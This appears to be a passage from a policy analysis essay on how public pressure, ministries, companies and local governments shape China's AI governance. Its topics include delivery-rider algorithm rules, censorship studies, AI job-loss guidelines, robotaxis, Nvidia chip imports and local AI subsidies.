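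Social insurance may prove to be the bigger change. In 2021 the seven agencies required it only for riders with an employment relationship, which Renwu had found that platform riders lacked. They encouraged it for the rest. Since then JD has promised full social insurance to its full-time riders, and Alibaba has promised to pay at least half the cost for its own, according to The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers*. JD's promise does not cover freelance riders. Meituan made a vaguer promise of better cover.

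None of this evidence compares riders' pay, speed or accidents before and after the rules. The Next Web asserts that deadlines kept shrinking and riders kept dying after 2021, but gives no figures over time. It cites a 2023 survey in which about half of riders earned between 4,000 and 5,999 yuan a month, and the death of a Hangzhou rider in September 2024 after 18-hour working days. Sheehan also thought, on anecdotal evidence, that the work remained gruelling.

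Officials are more positive. In September 2026 Zhao Shitang, a vice-minister in the Party department that deals with these workers, said that the government had extended its algorithm checks from eight companies to 25. *China to enhance gig workers' welfare* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that unreasonable order assignment and opaque pricing had been "effectively addressed". Zhao added that in some places the delivery clock now stops while a rider waits at a red light. That would remove a direct reason to run the light, but the "appropriately" relaxed deadlines of 2021 should already have allowed for such waits. Beijing probably would not have issued so many versions of the same instruction if the platforms had carried out the first.

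### Which complaints the government heard

The riders' story is the best-known example of the Chinese public shaping an AI rule. A more sceptical reading is that the government already wanted to tighten control over the platforms and allowed a complaint that suited it. Sheehan and Du suggest that officials might have found the article too inflammatory a few years earlier, when Beijing was championing the same companies.

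The dates only partly support the sceptics. Renwu's article came out about two months before the authorities halted Ant Group's stock market listing, so the magazine wasn't joining a visible campaign. Sheehan and Du doubt that any official ordered the article. The regulations did arrive at the height of the crackdown, when hurting Meituan carried little political risk. But officials issued further rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026, although they would be expected to lose interest once the crackdown eased after 2022 if the riders had been only a pretext.

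Another article in the same magazine shows more clearly how the government chooses which complaints to act on. In March 2020 Renwu interviewed Ai Fen, a doctor who had shared information about the new coronavirus although her hospital had told her to keep quiet. The interview disappeared from the internet within hours, but readers kept it circulating by rewriting it in emojis and with the words in reverse order. Both articles came from a magazine under a state-owned publisher and had a large, angry readership. Only the article about delivery workers, which embarrassed two private companies rather than the authorities, led to new rules.

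Riders who spoke for themselves fared worse than the journalists who wrote about them. Chen Guojiang, who led an alliance of several thousand delivery workers, posted a video in mid-February 2021 accusing Ele.me of withholding promised holiday bonuses. The video drew half a million views, and the company apologised. On 25 February police raided the flat Chen shared with other riders and took them away. Chen was later charged with "picking quarrels", according to SupChina's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* (2021). Five months later the seven agencies told platforms to pay riders properly and on time, so the authorities evidently objected to Chen's organising rather than to the complaint about pay.

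Fear of strikes may still have influenced the government. China Labour Bulletin, a group that tracks labour protests, counted ten strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019. In the last two of their ten points, the seven agencies told platforms to spot risks early, report them to local governments and settle routine disputes within 24 hours. They also told local officials to "resolutely safeguard social stability". These passages suggest that the agencies were worried about unrest. Public sympathy and fear of strikes would have pushed officials towards the same rules, so we can't tell from the rules which mattered more.

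The government therefore decided which complaint could become policy and who could voice it, but it didn't invent the complaint. Someone who knew only the Party's aims could have predicted that the CAC would regulate news apps, but would have had no reason to expect the same rule to include a clause on delivery workers' holidays.

The 2026 guidelines combine the same two responses. Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026) reports that workers must be able to learn about, take part in and choose the rules of the algorithms that direct them. Platforms must also consult unions and workers' representatives on pay, prices and delivery times, and carry out regular audits, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Algorithm Governance to Protect Gig Workers* (2026). The guidelines' opening sections, which Sinocism (2026) translated, call for guiding these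 workers to "listen to and follow the Party" and for Party organisations to cover all such groups by 2027.

In June 2026 China also voted for an International Labour Organization convention on platform work that includes the right to organise. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) notes that Chinese workers still can't form independent unions and can go to prison for organising. Riders who want a say in the algorithm's rules have to go through a union that the Party controls.

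## How far public anger moves the Chinese government: experiments and fears of job loss to AI

Unlike the delivery riders' case, most complaints in China never become famous. To find out how officials treat ordinary complaints, political scientists have sent in made-up ones and tracked which posts censors delete.

### Letters to two thousand counties

Most Chinese counties run online forums where residents can write to officials. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request for help on 2,103 of these forums, covering 73% of the country's counties. The request came from a fictional man who said he and his wife had both lost their jobs. He had a sick mother and a son at school, and his residential committee had told him he didn't qualify for Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households. About a quarter of the counties received only this request. For the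 others, the researchers added an extra sentence or two, assigned at random.

| What the letter added | Counties that replied | Counties that replied in public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% | 21% |
| Others nearby have the same problem, and "we'll try to figure out what we can do together" | About 42% | About 31% |
| The writer will report the problem to higher officials | About 40% | About 26% |
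| The writer is a long-standing, loyal Party member | About 36% | About 25% |

Both threats clearly raised the reply rate, by 10 and 8 percentage points, and the difference between them could be chance. The 4-point increase for Party loyalty could also be chance, but the plausible range for that effect is about −2 to +10 points, so the experiment doesn't show that loyalty has no effect.

The threat to complain to officials above the county is relevant to whether China acts as a single actor. A county has reason to worry about an unemployed man's letter to higher officials only if they have power over the county and don't already know what it is doing. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher levels of government use citizens' complaints to check on subordinates they can't easily monitor. Complaints therefore help Beijing get lower officials to carry out its orders faithfully, which gives it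 a reason to let people complain.

Replying takes little effort, though. The researchers measured whether a county wrote back about a benefit that already existed, and nearly six in ten counties did not reply even when threatened with collective action. Jinwen Wu, a predoctoral fellow at Stanford, later replicated the core analyses in a tutorial. The replication checks the statistics, but it can't show whether county officials would react the same way today, or whether ministries in Beijing react as counties do.

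### What the censors delete

Censors' choices give some idea of what the government fears. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, repeatedly checked whether they were still online, and found that about 13% had disappeared. They then identified 87 bursts of discussion, traced each to a real event, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times.

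When the event was a protest, or involved people or nationalist causes that had brought crowds out before, the share of posts deleted was 27 percentage points higher during the burst. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. Censors were no more likely to delete posts that attacked the government than posts that praised it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but censors deleted posts about it at one of the highest rates in the study. On a local site in Wenzhou, they also deleted posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had founded a group with more than 400 members and had the central government's support.

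The researchers could not see posts that websites had blocked before publication, so they ran an experiment. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites between April and July 2013. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events, depending on the event. Posts for and against the government were again censored at about the same rate.

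Censorship is also one of the best examples of China behaving like a single actor. Hundreds of companies and several levels of government have to agree on what to remove, and they usually remove it within a day. Yet King and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether a person or committee had set the rule about collective action, or whether the pattern emerged from the decisions of many censors. The sites also chose their own methods. When the researchers set up their own website, the software came with many options for censoring it, and the supplier's staff recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

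Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, think the finding about criticism is too strong and recommend a more conservative version. They point out that many of the posts from 2011 coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticise draft policies. Censors who leave invited criticism alone might still delete uninvited criticism. The 2013 experiment could have the same weakness, because the posts were randomised but their policy topics came from the news. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the theory with Tai's view that the Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The disappearance of Renwu's interview with the doctor Ai Fen in 2020 fits Tai's view better, since Ai had embarrassed the authorities without calling for protests.

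Even the conservative version suggests why officials might answer a complaint but punish the people who organise around it. Leaders who don't face competitive elections need another way to learn which officials and policies are making people angry, and open complaints provide one. Fixing a narrow grievance is also usually easier than facing a crowd. But an organisation can outlast the grievance and take up another. That would explain why the authorities issued rules on the riders' pay but criminally charged the man who had organised thousands of them.

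Fear of losing work to AI is a harder test of this mechanism. The riders wanted two companies to change their software, while workers whose jobs AI might take want protection from a technology that the government is promoting in every industry.

### Robotaxis and rice bowls in Wuhan

In 2024 the internet company Baidu was introducing driverless taxis in Wuhan under the name Radish Run. In late June a local taxi company published a letter about drivers' falling incomes. As Sheehan recounts in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026), most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had been hurting taxi drivers for years. But the part that spread online accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking someone's livelihood. About two weeks later a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian wasn't badly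 hurt, but the accident helped make robotaxis and rice bowls one of the most discussed topics on Chinese social media.

Sheehan also heard a more dramatic version, in which drivers held a kind of strike by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system was paralysed. He searched for any record of this and found none. Censors delete posts about this sort of event, so the lack of posts is only weak evidence against it. Sheehan adds that it would be unusual for censors to remove every trace, and that the story may be a rumour or a misunderstanding.

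Several influential people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan separately that the Wuhan dispute had made officials take job losses seriously. Their accounts are good evidence of what policy people believe but weaker evidence of what changed officials' minds, because people in a small policy community hear the same stories from one another. Sheehan gives the strike story some credence. One reason is that he finds the effect out of proportion to a brief argument online, and another is that collective action over economic harm tends to get the Party's attention. Wider anxiety about work may also help explain why the dispute mattered so much. The recovery people expected after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022 never fully reached ordinary wage earners, and many young people couldn't find jobs.

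Whatever officials thought about drivers' jobs, they let Baidu keep expanding. By 2026 Wuhan was the company's largest fully driverless area, at 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The cars left the streets because of a breakdown rather than concern about jobs. On the evening of 31 March 2026 many of them stopped in the middle of the road, which the police blamed on a system failure. Nobody was hurt. The next day Baidu stopped taking orders across the city, and the transport bureau began an investigation and told the company to fix the problem.

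The effects went beyond Wuhan. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China suspended robotaxi permits for several months and resumed them in July. In August some Wuhan users could hail the cars again, but only in outlying districts, and Baidu had still not publicly explained what went wrong. Some taxi drivers had meanwhile got their work back, according to a Guardian report by Amy Hawkins summarised in *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026). One night's software fault had helped them more than two years of argument about drivers' livelihoods. Regulators could treat stalled cars as a safety failure with an obvious remedy, but protecting drivers' jobs would have meant deciding that the cars should not succeed.

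### A clause becomes a policy

In early 2024, before the Wuhan dispute, Sheehan asked about a dozen Chinese policy people to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. Jobs came sixth. When he repeated the exercise in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. The participants advise the government and companies, so their worries matter despite the small sample. Still, Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific", and with only a dozen people, inviting different participants could move a risk several places. The change is believable because official documents changed in the same direction.

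| Date | Source | What it added | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | State Council, AI+ plan | Stronger assessment of the employment risks of AI applications | National plan |
| Late 2025 | National standard | General guidance on assessing how generative AI affects jobs | Voluntary |
| January 2026 | Labour ministry | Promise of a document on AI and employment | Announcement |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan | Promise to address the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment | National plan |
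| October 2026 | State Council's General Office | Job-risk reviews for some projects; caution in labour-intensive industries | Guidelines without penalties of their own |

The clause in the AI+ plan also called for officials to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. Sheehan first assumed nobody would carry out the risk assessments, but a couple of months later a standards group finished a national standard explaining how to do them. He compares this to the rules on labelling AI-generated content, which also started out vague.

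The labour ministry took longer to act on its promise to address AI's impact on jobs. Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reported the promise on 27 January, but nothing concrete had appeared by spring. In July the ministry issued two documents on AI and the workforce, one of which listed approved uses of AI in personnel work and social security, according to Trivium China's *Labor regulator addresses AI's role in HR and social security* (2026). In September the ministry and other departments recognised 11 new occupations, including technicians for robots that use AI (Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles*, 2026). Both steps helped AI spread into new work but did little for people who fear losing their jobs to it, such as taxi drivers.

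On 10 October Li Zhong, a vice-minister of labour, announced an initiative on AI and employment (Xinhua, *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances*, 2026). On 23 October the General Office of the State Council, rather than the ministry, issued guidelines, so they carry the authority of China's cabinet and apply to every province and ministry. The guidelines set out 18 tasks in six areas (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Many are things any government might promise, such as training, careers advice and help for small firms.

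Three of the tasks, given in full in Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026), go further. Officials should introduce AI first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers, and be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. If an AI project in a field with controlled market access could eliminate many jobs, they must assess that risk when they review the project. The government will also include AI in its existing system for preventing mass unemployment and draw up emergency plans.

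A robotaxi service needs permits, so it would probably fall under the second of these provisions. An official reviewing a service like Wuhan's would then have to consider the effect on drivers before the cars arrived, which nobody seems to have had to do in 2024. For most other projects, officials need only assess the risk in light of local conditions. But the General Office didn't set a limit on job losses or require anyone to reject a project that fails the assessment. It only encouraged companies to try a "buffer period", in which they would warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them find new roles.

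Provinces that compete to attract AI companies have a reason to interpret such wording loosely. The "moderate algorithm" instruction that the seven agencies issued in 2021 was about as vague, and officials had to repeat it for years. It is too early to know whether they will have to repeat these guidelines too.

### Dismissing someone because AI can do the job

Workers have won firmer protection from arbitrators and judges. Beijing's labour bureau publicised a case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company had broken the Labour Contract Law by firing someone whose work AI could now do. The law lets an employer end a contract when the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed materially, and the company argued that the rise of AI was such a change. A later Xinhua commentary, which Sheehan translates, explained that this argument fails because the change must be unforeseeable and outside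 both sides' control, whereas adopting AI is a business decision.

Companies can still replace people with software. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer who validly ends a contract because "objective circumstances" have changed normally owes a month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal was unlawful, the worker can ask for the job back or take double that amount. A company that loses the "objective circumstances" argument could therefore owe someone with ten years' service twenty months' pay instead of ten. It might still go ahead with the dismissal if it expects to save that person's wages for many years.

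Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow the transition and gain time. According to the Guardian report, courts have since also awarded compensation to white-collar workers whose employers replaced them with AI. But the October guidelines contain no general ban on such dismissals. The General Office seems to accept that some workers will lose their jobs, since it asks companies to warn those affected in advance.

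The rulings also protect only people with employment contracts. Hawkins cites a think tank's estimate that 320 million Chinese people, about 44% of the workforce, will be in flexible employment in 2026, twice as many as in 2019. Many of them have no such contract. The General Office promised to extend work-injury cover and encourage flexible workers to join the main pension scheme. But in a 2021 speech Xi warned against "welfarism" and blamed some Latin American governments for supporting lazy people with benefits they hadn't earned.

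Officials also try to manage the fear itself. In March 2026 the People's Daily told readers that AI was not taking their jobs and recommended lifelong learning. The Science and Technology Daily argued that anxiety about technology must be "controllable". It asked companies not to exaggerate what AI can do and platforms to stop promoting posts claiming that people will fall behind without it. Such advice might calm people frightened by advertising, but it would also make real job losses harder to discuss.

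### What the polls can tell outsiders

Chinese opinion of AI looks much more favorable in international polls. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of its Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. People often cite such figures as evidence that the Chinese public supports the country's AI drive.

The Ipsos results are a poor guide to fears about work. Ipsos polls online and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and well-off than the population, so it probably includes few taxi drivers. The question is also about products, and a person can like a chatbot while fearing its effect on their salary. Chinese users rushed to install the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026, and the writer Poe Zhao, quoted by Sheehan, saw this as "closer to grassroots career panic" than enthusiasm. The poll also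 predates most of the official alarm about jobs.

Respondents may also hide what they think, as King and colleagues warned about Chinese surveys in general. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this problem in 2024 with list experiments, in which each person reads several statements and says only how many are true for them, not which ones. Half the people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share agree with it. More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

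Saying AI worries you is much safer than saying you oppose the Party, so answers about AI are probably more honest. But AI is a national priority, and some respondents will give the answer they think sounds loyal. A rise in worry between two polls that ask the same question in the same way would be more informative than the level in either, provided people's fear of answering had not changed. For now, officials may learn more from the censored but lively argument on Chinese social media than foreigners learn from polls.

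### Pressure on AI's uses, not on its development

Public pressure in China has worked best on visible products, when an agency could order a company to fix a specific fault without anyone having to recognise an independent organisation. Threats to report a county official and outrage over an app's deadlines both fit this pattern. Taking a dispute to arbitration also works, because it turns a general fear into one person's claim under an existing law. Anger about whole occupations disappearing has led to assessments, training and promises, but there is little sign so far that it has stopped a company from introducing AI.

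This pressure has not visibly affected the development of the most advanced models. The October guidelines do not limit the size of training runs, the computing power labs may use or the capabilities of new models. Instead, the General Office tells officials to deepen the AI+ plan, use state investment funds to support AI companies and build open-source communities, with the stated aim of creating jobs. In 2026, Sheehan's policy people put jobs and misinformation far above catastrophic risk among the dangers of AI.

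Public anger has probably not affected the AI labs directly, because people outside a company don't notice a training run the way a delivery rider notices an app cutting a deadline. It could affect them indirectly, since higher severance bills and slower permits reduce what a Chinese company can earn by replacing workers, and so what it will pay for better models. That effect is probably small for now. In the year to July, new AI-related job advertisements on the recruitment platform Maimai rose almost ninefold, and by the end of 2025 more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers were using AI.

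Western writers who say that China will not slow down rarely specify whether they mean building AI or using it. China's cabinet has now told officials in writing to be careful about how fast they bring AI into industries that employ many people. An American negotiator could not treat that as interest in pausing frontier model development, because Beijing could slow the replacement of factory workers while its labs trained the largest models they had chips for.

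## Disagreements among ministries, companies and local governments

Ministries, companies and local governments in China have disagreed about AI since at least 2017. These disagreements alone don't show that China lacks a single decision-maker, because people argue inside any organisation. Who settled each dispute, and whether the losing side then obeyed, is better evidence.

### From the science ministry to the economic planners

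Leadership of China's AI policy has changed hands twice. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 national AI plan. According to Singer and Sheehan, the ministry set up advisory committees and directed money to research and applications. Officials thought China was behind and should develop AI first and regulate it later. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had only a marginal role at the time.

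Once algorithms were choosing what hundreds of millions of people saw, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took the lead with its rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. The science ministry dropped to a secondary role and pushed for ethics review committees. Economic growth of 8.4% in 2021 also helped the CAC by making strict rules seem affordable.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American developers were clearly ahead. China's economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Sheehan believes the top leaders decided they couldn't leave AI mainly to a content regulator. He says they made the NDRC, the economic planning body, the coordinator of AI policy in 2023 or 2024, probably in the second half of 2023.

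Sheehan tells readers to be sceptical of this account, and some parts of it have better support than others. The NDRC's signature on the generative AI rule of July 2023 is public record. Sheehan believes the NDRC was appointed coordinator, but he cites no document. He doesn't know whether it coordinates alone or one of its leaders chairs a small committee of several agencies, though he guesses that there is a committee. Sheehan labels as rumour the story that He Lifeng, the vice-premier who ran the NDRC until 2023, became personally worried about AI and jobs and commissioned a study.

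The signature supports the rest of the account. The NDRC had signed neither of the CAC's earlier AI rules, but it signed this one second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of an agency's influence, which affects budgets and careers. The rule came out at the very start of the period when Sheehan says the NDRC was given its new role, so the NDRC either got the role early in that period or was gaining influence before its formal appointment. The NDRC also tried to establish reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence, which would give it a say over other agencies' rules.

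Both the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) lost the lead on AI policy once the leaders' priorities changed. That looks more like a state with a final decision-maker than one in which agencies merely bargain. Even so, the CAC's first attempt at regulating chatbots suggests that the agencies ranked growth and control differently.

### How the generative AI rule changed in three months

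The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which nobody could do with text collected from the internet. The final version appeared in July and took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | No exemption | Exempt if the public can't use the product |
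| Training data | Guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment and filing | All services open to the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
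| Users' identities | Providers must check them | No such duty in this rule |
| Fixed fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | None; other laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

Some of these concessions were smaller than they appear. For example, the deep synthesis rule already required identity checks, and other laws still allowed fines. The important changes were to the duties on data and output, which now required a feasible effort from companies instead of a result they couldn't achieve.

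Singer and Sheehan credit scholars and companies with the changes. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, many of which appear in the final text. Companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Baidu had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft came out. Because both groups asked for much the same things, the final text doesn't show which group had more influence.

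One could still see this as a single actor changing its mind. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft, the Politburo, the Party's two-dozen-member top decision-making body, called for China to value the development of general AI and foster innovation while guarding against risks. The CAC may have been working from the old priorities until it received the new ones. Singer and Sheehan also suggest a reason unrelated to growth. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches a single user, while a viral post can reach millions. Officials who cared only about control might therefore have decided that chatbots needed less of it than they had first thought.

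These explanations account for the retreat better than they account for the draft. In April 2023 China's main AI regulator proposed requirements that would have crippled an industry that the country's leaders wanted to catch up with America's. The retreat came within three months, so an analyst who had taken the draft as China's decision would have been wrong.

The CAC has since reportedly taken a more helpful approach to companies. It accepted filings for 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. But the rule was in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose less sharply, from about 14 to about 20.

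### The AI law that China has not passed

According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a general AI law. The government then delayed the law and kept amending its separate rules. Singer and Sheehan describe this as part of the turn towards growth.

AI legislation came up again in March 2026, when the head of the legislature's standing committee promised only to step up research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The cabinet went further in May, promising to accelerate "comprehensive AI legislation" and improve the law on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). When the standing committee met in early November, it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest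 litigation and Antarctic activities. The only AI measure from the session that People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports is the ratification of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. China still had no comprehensive AI law at the start of December.

A general AI law would probably have to name a lead regulator and set out how to weigh control against growth. Agencies can avoid both questions while each writes its own rules, so rivalry among them may partly explain the delay in passing such a law. But even leaders who all agreed might prefer to wait, since an agency can rewrite a rule in three months and a national law takes much longer to change.

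### Nvidia's chips

Chinese AI developers want chips from the American company Nvidia because these are better for training large models than any they can buy at home. Officials also want strong Chinese models, but they want a Chinese chip industry too, and that industry needs customers. The government has therefore spent more than a year deciding how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy.

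| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2025 | CAC tells companies to cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China |
| January 2026 | Beijing approves purchases of more than 400,000 H200s, with conditions |
| May 2026 | Nvidia still has no H200 revenue from China |
| July 2026 | Officials tell companies that they may buy a limited number |
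| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent have received 10,000 H200s each |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres |

Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI, to comply with American export rules. Several companies had said they would buy tens of thousands before the CAC told them to stop, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Earlier official guidance had covered only the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, as The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* notes. The CAC regulates cybersecurity as well as content, and Beijing has said that American chips could be a cybersecurity risk. The CAC could therefore still make companies cancel chip orders after it had lost the lead on AI policy.

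The H200 is much more powerful and was Nvidia's best AI chip until late 2024. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200* reports that these three companies received approval in January, while others waited for theirs. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) adds that buyers had to purchase Nvidia products and domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio. If that ratio applies to the number of chips rather than to spending, companies buying 400,000 H200s would also have to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips.

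The approvals led to no deliveries for months. One person told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the licences were too restrictive and that customers weren't placing orders. American officials had meanwhile cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but no chips had been delivered, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In May Nvidia's finance chief said she didn't know whether China would allow any imports.

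In July officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, under half of what Beijing had approved in January, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A single data centre can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) describes the first known deliveries. The two companies received about a tenth of their American allowance, which *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts at up to 100,000 chips each. Most of that allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

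Officials won the argument over imports. Some of China's richest companies waited eight months after Trump's decision and then accepted a small ration. But the companies could also rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Officials had reason to tolerate this, since it gave the labs computing power and kept the mainland market for Chinese chipmakers.

The companies' spending plans are the best evidence that pressure from Beijing hadn't changed what they wanted. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, over a year after the CAC cancelled the September orders. It considered moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers only after Washington restricted overseas computing, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance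 are making similar changes. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China," even though it pushed the companies to buy Chinese chips, as Beijing has wanted for years.

The companies are pursuing their own interests even as they turn to Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips. Tencent may favour Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in, though Huawei will probably remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier. All three may struggle to get enough chips because Chinese factories can't keep up with demand. The shortage also weakens the official case for rationing Nvidia's chips. If Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can make, blocking the purchase of an H200 doesn't give them another sale this year, though it may reassure them that they will have customers once they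 expand.

Beijing's changes in policy on chip imports don't show whether it is a single actor. The analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) think the government is easing a temporary shortage while still aiming for self-sufficiency. A single planner with both goals would loosen the limits on chip imports when labs ran short and tighten them again later, but agencies that disagreed about the limits could produce the same pattern. In either case, the government enforced its limits but failed to persuade companies that Chinese chips were good enough.

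### Who builds China's models

Officials can refuse a company chips without deciding what it builds. Companies in China must file any public-facing generative AI model before launch, and these filings offer some evidence of who decides what to build. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filing records up to November 2025 and found that private companies had led both the development and deployment of models since 2023.

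State bodies mostly worked on infrastructure and specialised uses. China Telecom had filed five models, China Mobile three and the technology group Inspur seven. Tongji University's civil engineering college built CivilGPT, and an information centre in the Guangxi region built a model for Chinese and Southeast Asian law. The private companies also had different goals. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on general text models, and their founders have talked about AGI, but Qian considers this a minority position among leading developers. Alibaba's filings lean towards online shopping and Tencent's towards entertainment.

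Qian explains that counting filings has limits. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, so a hospital's chatbot counts as much as both combined. The records also omit models that companies use internally and all military work, where one would expect the most central direction.

Chen and Rithmire see a larger role for the state. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, which summarises their research, reports that state-linked bodies accounted for nearly 25% of the roughly 1,180 generative AI services registered by early 2026. That is compatible with Qian's finding, since private companies accounted for about three-quarters. But Chen and Rithmire also describe more than 2,000 government investment funds that put money into strategic industries. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH, so a private company can still have a local government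 among its owners.

A private company's success can also lead the state to tighten control over it. After DeepSeek released R1, the authorities in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, according to Singer and Sheehan. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The government hadn't planned R1, but after its release officials treated the people who made it as a national asset. The filings are therefore good evidence that private companies start most Chinese AI projects, but not that the state couldn't redirect them.

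### Why cities compete for AI

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of the models in Qian's data. They have the most money and talent, and their local governments pay companies to move there.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan called on local governments to "construct national AI industrial parks" and "national AI mass innovation bases". Bartley notes that the plan stressed national competitiveness much more than coordination, so a city had little reason to check whether its neighbour was already building the same thing.

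Career incentives pushed officials in the same direction. The Party decides who gets promoted, has long judged local leaders heavily on growth and investment, and usually moves them on after a few years. A new AI park or computing centre is finished, or at least under construction, by the time a mayor comes up for promotion. If it later stands empty, a successor bears the loss. An ambitious mayor can therefore waste money without defying Beijing, since the project is meant to impress it.

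From 2013 to 2018, Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and the 2017 plan turned many of them towards AI. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The plan can't explain all of that rise, because it appeared only in July 2017. The government funds did make a difference inland, where they invested in places that private investors ignored.

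Another round of spending followed in 2025. Liaoning, a province known for heavy industry, responded directly to Beijing's AI+ initiative with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. After DeepSeek's success early that year, local governments and state-owned companies also hurried to adopt its models despite large debts. Private investors were more cautious, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 was almost 50% lower than a year earlier.

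Many cities also pay companies for each model they file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million (about $715,000) in 2025, more than the roughly $535,000 MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens (word fragments that language models process), a low threshold given that leading developers train on trillions. Dozens of other cities in the five leading provinces pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan.

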